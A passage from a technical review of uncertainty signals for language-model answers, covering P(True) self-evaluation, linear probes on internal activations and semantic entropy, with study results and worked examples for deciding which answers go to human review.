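The model first answers the question as usual. Software then puts the question and answer into a new prompt, such as "Question: Which river flows through Prague? Proposed answer: the Vltava. Is the proposed answer correct? Reply with one word, True or False." The score comes from the probabilities of the first token of the reply. Each spelling is a separate token, so Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, adds up the common variants, including those with capitals or a leading space:

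P(True) = T / (T + F)

where T is the total probability of the variants of "True" and F is the total for "False".

Suppose the model gives "True" a probability of 0.50, "True" with a leading space 0.10, "true" 0.04, "False" 0.14 and "false" 0.02, with the remaining 0.20 going to other tokens. The variants of "True" sum to T = 0.64 and those of "False" to F = 0.16, so the score is 0.64/0.80, or 0.80. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, use only the likeliest variant of each word, which gives 0.50/0.64, or 0.78. *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (2026) uses the probability of the single token "True", here 0.50. That score falls whenever the model is likely to start its reply with some other word, even if it gives "False" almost no probability.

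P(True) can take any value between 0 and 1, so ties are rare. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) prompted a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model for confidence scores on 10,705 answers. Scores given with the answers took only 8 distinct values, and scores from a separate judging request took 13. P(True) also takes less computation than sample agreement, since the model processes the question and answer once more and generates a single token.

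Wang and colleagues compared these signals using Llama 3.1 70B and their MACE questions.

| Signal | AUROC, one correct answer | AUROC, one to six correct answers | Mean confidence, one correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number stated with the answer | 0.584 | 0.558 | 94.8% |
| Number stated in a follow-up | 0.665 | 0.639 | 63.6% |
| P(True), share of sampled verdicts | 0.681 | 0.635 | 79.3% |
| P(True), token probability | 0.729 | 0.667 | 79.2% |
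| P(True), token probability, with candidate answers shown | 0.760 | 0.711 | 88.1% |
| Self-consistency, 20 samples | 0.802 | 0.753 | 51.3% |

P(True) ranked answers better than stated confidence did but worse than self-consistency. On questions with one correct answer, mean P(True) was 79.2%, 31 percentage points above the model's 48% accuracy. On questions with six correct answers, it fell only to 75.4%, a drop about a quarter as large as self-consistency's. P(True) has the model judge a single answer, which doesn't require choosing among several good ones.

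### The 2022 experiments

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic introduced P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They tested models of 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters on five tasks: trivia questions, the missing last word of a passage, arithmetic, school word problems and short Python programs. They gave the model the options "(A) True" and "(B) False" and computed the score from the probabilities of the two labels.

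Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones but was poorly calibrated. Typical answers scored close to 50% whether or not they were correct. Adding 20 worked examples improved calibration more than AUROC. The examples came from the same dataset as the questions, so a deployer who wants this benefit has to grade some answers from the actual task. On word problems and programs, where answers are long, a fixed prompt with six general examples appeared to work better than the 20 from the same dataset.

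The researchers also showed the model five of its own answers, sampled at temperature 1, before asking whether one of them was true. Seeing these samples considerably improved the model's judgments on the three short-answer tasks, but helped less with word problems and programs.

Self-evaluation improved with model size on almost every task. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were more accurate than the model's answers in general, by a margin that also grew with size. The trend was harder to see in the Brier score on some tasks. For example, the smallest models got nearly every program wrong, so they could get a good Brier score by giving every program a P(True) near zero.

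These were pretrained models without the later training that turns them into assistants. Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested versions trained on human feedback and found them badly calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Raising the temperature to 2.5 mostly fixed this. The same adjustment would turn a P(True) of 0.99 into 0.86 without changing how answers rank by P(True).

### Newer models

P(True) still ranks answers from more recent open models fairly well, but it is poorly calibrated. Yeom and colleagues tested ten instruction-tuned models of 3 to 14 billion parameters in six languages. The average AUROC was 0.82 on trivia, 0.80 on questions about particular countries' history and culture, and 0.69 on multiple-choice exam questions. The calibration error was between 0.27 and 0.37.

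Model size alone does not predict how well a model judges its own answers. Phalod tested five models of 1.1 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions and compared P(True) with the length-normalized likelihood of the chosen option. P(True) raised the AUROC of Qwen2.5 7B from 0.555 to 0.886 on science questions, but only from 0.593 to 0.667 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. It lowered the AUROC of the slightly larger DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B on both sets, from 0.614 to 0.494 on TruthfulQA. This model was trained to reason before answering, and Phalod computed P(True) from the first token, which may have lowered its scores. Qwen's large gain is also partly due to a weak baseline, since the unnormalized log-probability of an option was often a better score than the normalized likelihood.

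*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of self-checking, covering nine tasks and 37 open models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model reasons in writing and then labels an answer correct or incorrect, so the results concern verdicts rather than token probabilities. The main measure, verifier gain, is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. If a deployer reviews every rejected answer, the gain equals the drop from the overall error rate to the residual risk. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and the checker accepts 63 of the right answers and 18 of the 30 wrong ones. Accuracy among the 81 accepted answers is 77.8%, so the gain is 7.8 percentage points.

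Lu and colleagues found that the gain from self-checking was small and did not increase with a model's own accuracy. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 improved somewhat, but the stronger reasoning models from Qwen3 and DeepSeek barely improved. One explanation is that these models already check their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for the older families. This explanation is also consistent with the 2022 trend, which came from models that did no such checking.

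The measure explains part of the result, because a model that is right 90% of the time cannot gain more than ten percentage points. But accurate models were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers, and the limit does not affect that rate. Those errors may be harder to spot.

### Prompts, reasoning and interfaces

Small changes to the checking prompt can affect the results. With Qwen2.5 1.5B on TruthfulQA, Phalod got an AUROC of 0.548 when asking whether the proposed answer was correct and 0.620 when asking the model to audit it. When Yeom and colleagues translated the checking instruction but not the answer, the average AUROC changed by at most 0.02 and the calibration error by up to 0.04. Individual scores could change much more. One correct French answer scored 1.00 with English or French instructions but less than 0.001 with Chinese or Hindi ones. A deployer should therefore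 use the same checking prompt for every answer and set a new threshold whenever the prompt changes.

Showing alternatives also improved the ranking in the MACE test, from 0.729 to 0.760, but it made the model more overconfident. If the alternatives have to be sampled, P(True) also loses its compute advantage. A deployer who already has 20 samples can calculate self-consistency, which did better on the same questions.

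If the model reasons before its verdict, the probability of "True" depends on the reasoning it happened to write. When that reasoning ends by rejecting the answer, the model will almost certainly output "False", however doubtful the argument was. The deployer can recover a graded score by sampling the reasoning several times and averaging the verdicts, but this takes much more compute. More reasoning doesn't necessarily help, either. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) found that higher reasoning effort barely changed how accurately GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 checked facts overall. It made GPT-5.4 more likely to accept both true and false statements, and made Gemini 3 less biased towards acceptance.

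Formatting can also move the verdict away from the start of the reply. *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* notes that some models begin their reply with asterisks for bold text, and reasoning models begin with a special thinking token. The software then has to find where "True" or "False" appears and read the probabilities there.

Many interfaces return only the most likely tokens, for example the top 20. If "False" is missing from the list and the software counts its probability as zero, the score is exactly 1, and all such answers tie. This does little harm when the review budget is small, because the ties are among the answers that look safest. If both "True" and "False" are missing, there is no score. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) leaves such answers out of its results, but a deployer can't do that and should probably send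 them to a reviewer.

When the interface returns no probabilities, the deployer can ask for the verdict many times and count how often it is "True". In the MACE test, this gave the same mean confidence as the token probability but a lower AUROC (0.681 against 0.729), probably because answers with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 both get "True" nearly every time and so get the same score.

### Can a model judge what it doesn't know?

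The main objection to P(True) is that a model lacking the knowledge to answer a question also lacks the knowledge to judge its answer. If it has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it will give that answer and then confirm it. P(True) would then miss the same consistent errors that sample agreement misses. Phalod's weaker results on TruthfulQA fit this objection, since the wrong options there are popular misconceptions.

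Proponents reply that checking can be easier than answering. A person who cannot recall a name may still recognize it, and checking a Sudoku solution takes far less time than finding one. Davidson and colleagues tested this for facts by training eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on invented statements, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models could recognize a correct answer before they could produce it, and when training moved on to other facts, they kept the ability to recognize it longer than the ability to produce it.

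GPT-5.4 showed the same gap on real facts. It was right half the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When shown a score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. If those rates held for its own answers, it would accept 40 correct answers and 6 wrong ones out of every 100. Reviewers would see the other 54, and the error rate among released answers would fall from 50% to 13%.

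The real benefit is probably smaller, because the researchers supplied the wrong scores, whereas a model's own wrong answer is one it found plausible. Kadavath and colleagues likewise suggest that models have more trouble judging their own answers than options written by people. The gap also depends on how much the model's training data covered a subject. For old lottery numbers, the models Davidson and colleagues tested could neither recall nor recognize the right answer, as the objection predicts. For well-covered facts they could do both, which left few errors to catch.

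P(True) is particularly weak at catching outdated facts. When the researchers trained a model on a new answer to replace an old one, the model gave the new answer but still accepted both as true. P(True) may therefore fail to flag an answer that names a former officeholder.

Lu and colleagues found that checking helped more on mathematics and logic puzzles than on questions about general or specialist knowledge. This seems to conflict with the results on invented facts, but most of their knowledge questions were multiple-choice. A model that picks from a list is already recognizing an answer rather than recalling it, so checking the answer afterwards adds little.

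### Favouring its own text

Models may also rate their own writing too highly. The evidence is mixed and comes mostly from studies in which a model compares answers from different sources. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that, of 20 models, 8 favoured their own text, 9 disfavoured it and 3 showed almost no bias. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found that most judges favoured answers from their own model or model family, even after it accounted for human ratings and the judgments of six unrelated judges.

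Some of the measured self-preference is an artefact of the judge's uncertainty. A judge that cannot tell which of two answers is better will sometimes choose its own by chance, and a simple count includes these choices as self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrects for this in four earlier studies and attributes an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to such uncertainty, though some bias remains.

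Self-preference also does less harm to a review queue than to a comparison between models, because every answer in the queue may come from the same model. Suppose self-preference multiplies the odds of "True" by 2.7 for every answer. A score of 0.50 becomes 0.73, and a score of 0.80 becomes 0.92. A fixed threshold of 0.86 would then release the second answer without review, but a fixed review budget would select the same answers as before because their order is unchanged. The ranking gets worse only if self-preference raises the odds more for wrong answers than for right ones.

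### A different model as judge

A second model may not share the first one's mistakes. Lu and colleagues found the largest gains when the checker came from a different model family, smaller gains when it came from the same family, and the smallest when a model checked itself. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often the checker accepted wrong ones. Training for reasoning made the Qwen models worse at checking themselves but better at checking other families. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of outside checkers, because a strong model checking other families mostly sees answers from weaker models, which leave more room for improvement.

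The judge's ability also matters. When Kadavath and colleagues had models of different sizes judge one another, larger models were better judges, and answers from smaller models were easier to judge. A small model may therefore be a poor check on a much stronger one, even if it makes different mistakes.

An outside judge is also not necessarily better than the other kinds of score. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) found that sample agreement and token probabilities consistently did better than language-model judges on question-answering benchmarks. A weighted average of several scores, tuned on answers already marked right or wrong, usually did better than any one of them. In tests by Alves and Vermeersch, a separate model built for such decisions had an AUROC only 0.03 higher than Gemma judging its own answers, and both did worse than the answer's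 average token probability.

If the provider of the answering model hides log-probabilities, the deployer can use an open model as the judge, giving it the question and answer and calculating P(True) from its probabilities.

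## Probes on the model's internal states

A deployer can apply a probe to the model's internal activations instead of asking the model about its answer, as in P(True). A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that the deployer trains on answers already marked right or wrong and then runs alongside the model.

### Building a probe

The deployer collects questions, has the model answer them, and marks each answer right or wrong. For every answer, software stores the activations at one chosen layer and one chosen token, such as the last token of the answer. The result is a list of numbers h, with 3,584 entries in Qwen 2.5 7B. The deployer then fits a logistic regression, which gives each entry a weight. With weights θ and a constant b, the estimated probability that an answer is correct is

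P(correct | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ·h + b)))

where θ·h is the inner product: multiply each entry by its weight and add up the results. If h had only two entries, 2 and 1, with weights 0.8 and −0.5 and b = 0.1, the sum would be 1.2 and the probability 0.77.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, choose the weights that minimize

(1/N) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(θ·hᵢ + b))) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

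where yᵢ is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The first term is small when right answers get high scores and wrong answers get low ones. The second term keeps the weights small. Without it, a probe with 3,584 weights could fit the labels of a few hundred answers perfectly and still fail on new ones.

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) use a simpler method. They average the activations separately for right and wrong answers, and use the difference between the two averages as the direction w. The score for an activation h is (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖, where μ is the midpoint between the averages. The score is not a probability, but a budget policy requires only a ranking. Training on 10,000 stored activations took less than three minutes on an ordinary processor.

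Running a probe requires computing one inner product. For Qwen 2.5 7B, that takes 3,584 multiplications, while generating a single token takes billions. The obstacle is that a probe needs access to the model's activations, which usually means running an open model.

### Three training targets

A probe learns to predict whatever its training labels record. Researchers have used labels for whether an answer is correct, whether the model can answer the question (P(IK)), and whether the model's sampled answers disagree.

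| Target | Label | Errors it can flag | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The answer is right or wrong | Varying and consistent errors that resemble those in training | Errors of an unfamiliar kind |
| P(IK) | Share of sampled answers that are right | Errors on questions the model usually gets wrong | An unlucky error on a question it usually gets right |
| Semantic entropy | High or low entropy among samples | Errors that vary between samples | Consistent errors |

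Only a probe trained on correctness labels can learn to recognize consistent errors. Phillips and colleagues show this with Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA, where many right and wrong answers had a semantic entropy of zero. A correctness probe gave these answers different scores and often rated the wrong ones as riskier. Its AUROC was 0.888, compared with 0.844 for semantic entropy. For Llama 3.2 3B, semantic entropy did better, with an AUROC of 0.884 compared with 0.813 for the probe, so the probe's advantage depends on the model.

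### P(IK) in 2022

Kadavath and colleagues drew 30 answers at temperature 1 to each trivia question. If 20 were right, for example, the training data contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". They added an output to the model, called P(IK), to predict these labels, and finetuned the whole model together with it. A probe in the strict sense leaves the model unchanged, so P(IK) is not one, but later probes that predict success from the question followed its approach.

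The table gives the AUROC of P(IK) for the 52-billion-parameter model. Here, AUROC measures how well P(IK) separates questions that the model gets right more than half the time from the rest.

| Test task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, last words and Python |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Missing last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
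| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Word problems were in neither training set, so the rise from 0.624 to 0.752 suggests that varied training data helps on new tasks. Calibration transferred less well. The model trained only on trivia gave nearly every missing-word passage a low score.

P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, although the training data contained only questions without added context. Hints for word problems also raised P(IK), but misleading hints partly fooled the model. A high P(IK) does not always reflect knowledge, because some questions are easy to guess. A model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 will be right about three times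 in four if it picks at random.

### Semantic entropy probes and single-pass regressors

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained probes to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness. For each question, they stored the model's activations for one greedy answer, drew ten more answers at temperature 1, and computed discrete semantic entropy. They split the entropies into high and low groups, making each as uniform as possible, and fitted a logistic regression to predict the group from the activations. Training doesn't require anyone to mark answers, and the trained probe needs no extra samples.

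The probes predicted high entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95 on short answers from four models of 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. They found wrong answers about as well as correctness probes did on the tasks used for training, and did better on other tasks, by 2.2 to 10.5 AUROC points depending on the model and the length of the answers. Semantic entropy computed from ten samples still did better than the probes.

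Kossen and colleagues suggest that probes for entropy transfer better than probes for correctness because entropy is a property of the model, while correctness depends on outside facts and sometimes on noisy marking. But probes trained on entropy labels can also learn shortcuts. With Llama 2 7B, AUROC was very high on biomedical questions even in early layers. Many of those questions have yes-or-no answers, which allow few different meanings, so the probe may only have recognized the type of question.

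A regressor can also use token probabilities from a single pass to estimate the uncertainty that sampling would measure. Bono, Belotti and Palmonari (2025), in *Efficient Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-based Entity Linking in Tabular Data*, trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict the entropy over ten runs. Its inputs were the highest token probability and the entropy at each of the first ten generated tokens. The model being assessed matched table cells to database entries from a list of candidates, a task that is easier to score than free-form text. Across five models, the regressor ranked doubtful answers better than perplexity did, but usually worse than actual sampling. It needed only 200 to 400 of the 2,000 cells for training.

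Such a regressor cannot detect errors that are the same in every run, and the results show that this limitation matters more for good models. Gemma-2-9B got 19% of the cells wrong in all ten runs, and about half of those cells showed no variation between runs. For the much less accurate Gemma-2-2B, only one in seven of the cells it got wrong in all ten runs showed no variation.

### Which token and which layer

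A probe that reads the last token of the prompt produces its score before the model writes anything, so the deployer can send a question straight to a person without generating an answer. But the score is the same whether the model then answers correctly or not. Activations at the end of the answer also reflect what the model wrote, and Kossen and colleagues predicted entropy slightly better from them. The later position usually makes more sense for escalation, since the answer already exists.

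Probes commonly use the last token's activations because these can draw on all the text before it. The alternative is to average the activations over the whole answer, but one wrong date in a long answer may hardly change that average. This is one reason to score long texts token by token.

Probes on early layers generally work worst. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that performance levelled off around the middle of the network, and the best layer was usually between the middle and the end. Kossen and colleagues found that late layers were best for short answers, while middle layers were more often best for long ones. They explain that the final layers mostly prepare the next token, which in a long sentence may have little to do with whether the answer is certain.

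Deployers should use separate data to choose which layer to probe. Kazei (2026) notes in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* that taking the best of 29 layers gives a probe a small apparent advantage even if the activations contain no signal.

### Knowledge or features of the question

A probe can predict errors without detecting what the model knows. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) describe several such shortcuts in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*. If a model is good at science and bad at history, a probe can do well by recognizing history questions. It can also learn that yes-or-no questions are easier to guess correctly. Incomplete answer keys create another shortcut. If the key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, a model that names another of his fields is marked wrong, and the probe learns to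 expect errors on questions of that kind.

Seo and colleagues estimate the model's own contribution by subtraction:

contribution of the model's state ≈ score of the full probe − score from question information alone

When both sources contain the same information, this credits it to the question.

Shortcuts can still catch errors, so a deployer whose questions never change may not mind them. But they can't separate two history questions of equal difficulty, and they fail when the mix of questions changes. If the question text predicts errors equally well, the deployer doesn't need the activations in the first place. Researchers therefore compare probes with control classifiers:

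| Control | Explanation it rules out if the probe does clearly better | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words classifier, which uses the question's word counts | Individual words predict the errors | The probe recognizes topic or difficulty from meaning |
| Same probe with shuffled labels | The probe fits noise, or the test is faulty | The probe uses surface features |
| Same probe on a randomly initialized network | Any network of this design passes on enough of the input | Training taught the network to represent difficulty in general |
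| Probe on a different trained model | Any capable model can judge the question's difficulty | Few, if the other model is equally good at reading the question |

Shuffling the labels is the weakest of these controls. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) used it with probes that sort retrieved evidence into three classes. Average accuracy fell to 0.332, almost exactly chance, compared with 0.69 to 0.91 with the real labels, so the probes had learned something real about the classes. But shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and the words of the question, so a probe that relies only on those words would pass this test too.

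The untrained network is a stricter control. Its activations still depend on the prompt, because even layers with random weights mix the input and pass it on. If a probe does no better on the trained network than on the untrained one, it has not detected anything the model learned.

The advantage of probes over controls based on the question text varies widely between models. Kazei built 784 questions that included obscure facts from before the models' training cutoff, so that a probe could not succeed just by detecting recent dates. For Qwen3-1.7B, using activations improved accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points over the best text-based control, and did slightly worse than the control on the obscure questions. For Llama 3.2 3B, the margin was 21 to 25 points on PopQA and TriviaQA. This may be because Llama 3's developers trained it to refuse questions that it would otherwise answer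 confidently and wrongly. Ghosh and colleagues predicted disagreement between Qwen2.5's samples, and found that predictions from the question's words mostly matched the probe's on factual recall.

The choice of baseline also affects which explanations for a probe's success can be ruled out. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.881 for predicting whether a program will pass its tests, compared with 0.657 for prompt length. This rules out length as the explanation, but the words of the task could still explain the result. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a classifier that used the words and lengths of questions and answers reached only 0.56 to 0.59 when predicting whether a model would endorse its answer, change it, and get the second attempt right. Surface text was therefore a poor explanation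 for the probe's success on those tasks.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) gives the opposite result for models that wrote conclusions from premises. For a 4-billion-parameter model, ten visible features of the answer, such as length and completeness, had an AUROC of 0.947, against 0.818 for the probe. Many wrong answers were fragments, recognizable from the text alone. Grading by keyword overlap hid this difference, because the overlap also depends on surface features. It also marked 15.7% of answers correct, while a stricter judgment marked 5.5%.

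### Comparisons with another model

Text-based controls may miss difficulty that a capable reader would recognize. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) therefore trained probes to predict one model's errors from another model's activations on the same question, using Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. On complete test sets, these probes generally predicted errors as well as probes trained on the model's own activations, with a small exception for Gemma on factual questions.

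One reason is that two models succeed or fail together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. Ashuach and colleagues therefore also tested the probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On the factual questions in this subset, a model's own activations had a small advantage, between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUROC on TriviaQA when averaged over layers. The reported figures imply that even the model's own probe was not far above chance on these questions. The advantage was absent in early layers and grew with depth, which fits the idea that later activations reflect whether the model has retrieved the fact. On mathematics questions, there was no consistent advantage at any depth.

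Kadavath and colleagues found a similarly small effect in 2022 with two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different data. Each model's average P(IK) was higher on questions that only it answered correctly than on questions that only the other model did (0.463 versus 0.408 for the first model, and 0.477 versus 0.409 for the second).

So probes do detect some knowledge specific to the model, but much of their success comes from detecting which questions are hard. This may help deployers of closed models, who could run an open model on the same questions and train a probe on its activations to predict the closed model's errors. In a further test by Ashuach and colleagues, activations from the three smaller models predicted Qwen3-32B's errors about as well as its own activations did. They did not test whether this holds for a much stronger closed model.

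Comparing two answers to the same question controls for the question's difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that activations from early in the reasoning added little to a difficulty score when comparing answers across questions. These activations still helped to tell right from wrong answers to the same question, which a probe that reads only the prompt can't do.

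### Why probes fail on new tasks

Distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data a probe is later used on, hurts probes because many directions in the activations may correlate with errors on one task. The training data does not show which of these directions will also correlate with errors on another task. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained probes on trivia questions and compared them with a classifier that used a text embedding of the question. The table shows AUROCs for two of their six models.

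| Test questions | Llama 3.1 8B: probe | Llama 3.1 8B: text | Llama 3.3 70B: probe | Llama 3.3 70B: text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (training task) | 0.804 | 0.852 | 0.826 | 0.759 |
| Countries of cities | 0.732 | 0.663 | 0.880 | 0.672 |
| Birth years | 0.722 | 0.630 | 0.708 | 0.583 |
| Olympic medals | 0.680 | 0.623 | 0.770 | 0.568 |
| School word problems | 0.534 | 0.558 | 0.499 | 0.573 |

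On trivia, the text classifier beat the probe for five of the six models. On the other factual questions, the probe usually did better, so the activations contain a signal that carries over between factual tasks better than the text does. Testing only on trivia, the training task, would have hidden this. The same probes reached 0.78 to 0.86 on simple sums, so the presence of numbers doesn't explain their near-chance results on word problems.

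Azizian and colleagues tested transfer among seven datasets and similarly found that probes transferred among general-knowledge tasks but mostly failed between general knowledge, biology and mathematics. The cosine similarity between most pairs of probe weights was below 0.5, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. If two probes' directions are perpendicular, activations can move along the new task's error direction without changing the old probe's score.

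Similarity explains only about a third of the variation in transfer performance (the correlation was 0.59). Quite different directions can have similar effects. Kazei also found three directions in Qwen3-1.7B, between 50 and 81 degrees apart, that each turned most wrong answers into the opening words of a refusal when added to the activations.

A threshold chosen on some tasks can also fail on a new one. Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six tasks and tested them on a seventh, aiming to accept at most 30% of wrong answers. The default threshold accepted 34% on average, but in a fifth of cases it accepted 69% or more. A conformal method designed for several tasks reduced the average to 9%, but it accepted only 24% of correct answers, so a deployer would have to send the other 76% to reviewers.

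### Probes that transfer better

Training on more varied data has had mixed results in helping probes work on new tasks. It improved P(IK) on unseen word problems, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that directions learned from trivia transferred better than those learned from narrow datasets. But Azizian and colleagues saw large drops in performance when they trained on all tasks except the target. A probe with 16 small networks and a mechanism for choosing among them did no better than a linear probe trained on the same tasks.

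The choice of model may matter more. Kazei moved probes between three datasets without refitting them, and the probes for Llama 3.2 3B kept about 81% of their advantage over always guessing the more common class. Transfer collapsed for the Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B probes. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues likewise found the most consistent transfer in their largest model, Llama 3.3 70B.

Other methods try to reduce the influence of the question. Seo and colleagues ask the model to answer in one word, which concentrates its confidence in a single token. This worked particularly well on datasets with few question shortcuts but has limitations for long answers. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) describes subtracting the activations for a passing and a failing program for the same problem, one from the other. This cancels out the features of the problem, and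 the main direction among the remaining differences becomes the probe.

### What a model update costs

A new model version gives different answers and represents text differently, so the probe's old weights may no longer work. The deployer has to collect new answers and activations, grade the answers, and refit the probe and its threshold. Fitting takes minutes, but collecting activations takes longer. It took up most of the roughly 160 hours of GPU time that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues needed for their six models.

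Marking the answers can take more work. The same researchers got robust results with as few as 160 labelled answers, and 2,560 matched the performance of the full set of 48,540. If a person takes two minutes per answer, 160 labels take a little over five hours and 2,560 take about 85. A deployer with reference answers can reuse them, and software can often mark short answers, but people will usually need to mark free-form reports.

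Ordinary review also produces labels, but only for answers that the old score flagged. Those labels would cover few of the errors that the old score missed, so the deployer should also mark a random selection of released answers. A semantic entropy probe can be trained without answers marked right or wrong, though setting its threshold still requires them. Training it on 1,000 questions requires generating and comparing 11,000 answers.

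## How the signals track factual errors

Sampling-based scores miss errors that a model repeats in every sample. A correctness probe can catch some of these errors, so which method works better on factual questions depends partly on how often errors repeat.

### Semantic entropy against a probe

Phillips and colleagues compared the two on four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Their probe reads activations from the prompt, before the model generates an answer. The AUROCs are for TriviaQA.

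| Model | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe | Rank correlation of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.54 |

Neither score is best for all four models. The correlations are moderate, so the two review queues would differ considerably, and a combined score might catch errors that one score misses.

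To test this, Phillips and colleagues fitted a logistic regression with two inputs, the entropy score and the probe's estimate. They also tried it on BioASQ and on MedicalQA, a set of open-ended questions adapted from medical exams. Averaged over the four models, the combination had a higher AUROC than entropy alone on all three datasets, and it usually lowered the excess area and the target calibration error too. The main exception was semantic entropy on MedicalQA, where adding the probe did not reliably bring the error rate closer to its target. They suggest that the probe is harder to calibrate when the model gets many questions wrong. Because they fitted the regression and the probe on the same answers, the combination looks slightly better than it is.

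Combining semantic entropy with a probe matters most when the target error rate is low. Suppose 600 of 1,000 answers have a semantic entropy of 0, and 90 of those 600 are wrong. Even the strictest usable entropy threshold releases all 600 without review, with an error rate of 15%, so entropy alone can't meet a 10% target. If a probe can pick out 400 of the 600 that contain 30 errors, releasing only those 400 lowers the error rate to 7.5%.

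Phillips and colleagues found such a floor for Ministral 8B on BioASQ. Sequence likelihood, semantic entropy and a semantic entropy probe all failed to bring the error rate down to 15% without withholding nearly every answer. Adding the correctness probe lowered the floor and kept measured error rates closer to their targets. When no threshold met a target, Phillips and colleagues recorded the model's ordinary error rate, so some missed targets may be cases where the system would have released no answers. In those cases, a deployer would have an overloaded review team rather than unsafe releases.

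### How often errors repeat

Estimates of how often errors repeat differ widely, mostly because researchers define repetition differently. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) counts an error as repeated only when all ten answers sampled for a question are identical, which was true of about 12% of Llama 3 8B's errors on SQuAD. This definition leaves out errors that the model repeats in different words, so the share with zero semantic entropy is probably higher.

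Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, instead counted the errors for which every sampled answer fell into one cluster, so that discrete semantic entropy was 0. They tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B on seven datasets, usually with ten answers per question at temperature 1. The share of errors that fit this description ranged from 39% on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, to 99% on summaries of invented financial texts.

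Answers in one cluster can still differ. Pawar and colleagues clustered answers by embedding similarity instead of using an entailment model. An answer joined an existing cluster if its cosine similarity to the cluster's first member met a threshold, set between 0.80 and 0.95 depending on the dataset. Two summaries of the same text could easily meet this threshold even if one gives a growth rate of 3.2% and the other 3.7%. The same similarities can also be used to calculate a graded entropy without clusters. For GPT-5.4's summaries, the graded entropy had an AUROC of 0.750, compared with 0.492 for the clustered version, so clustering discarded differences between the summaries that tracked errors. For GPT-4.1-mini's summaries, though, the graded entropy was no better than chance (0.468).

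*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines only confident errors, where the greedy answer's tokens had a geometric mean probability of at least 0.95. This excludes most errors. It reports that at temperature 0.7, 68.4% of Mistral-7B's confident errors and 72.3% of Qwen3-8B's persisted across ten samples. At temperature 1, which Farquhar and colleagues used for semantic entropy, the figures were 44.1% and 49.5%.

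It is also unclear what the percentage counts. The paper describes it once as the share of errors that the model keeps repeating and once as the share of samples that repeat the error. The reported entropies favour the second reading. For Mistral-7B at temperature 0.7, the average entropy over ten samples was 0.782, presumably in nats like the paper's other entropies. If 68.4% of the errors had an entropy of 0, the other 31.6% would need to average 2.47, but the entropy of ten samples cannot exceed 2.303 nats. On the second reading, a typical confident error recurs in about seven of ten samples. This would make it look fairly safe, but many such errors would still show some disagreement between samples.

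### Signals that remain when samples agree

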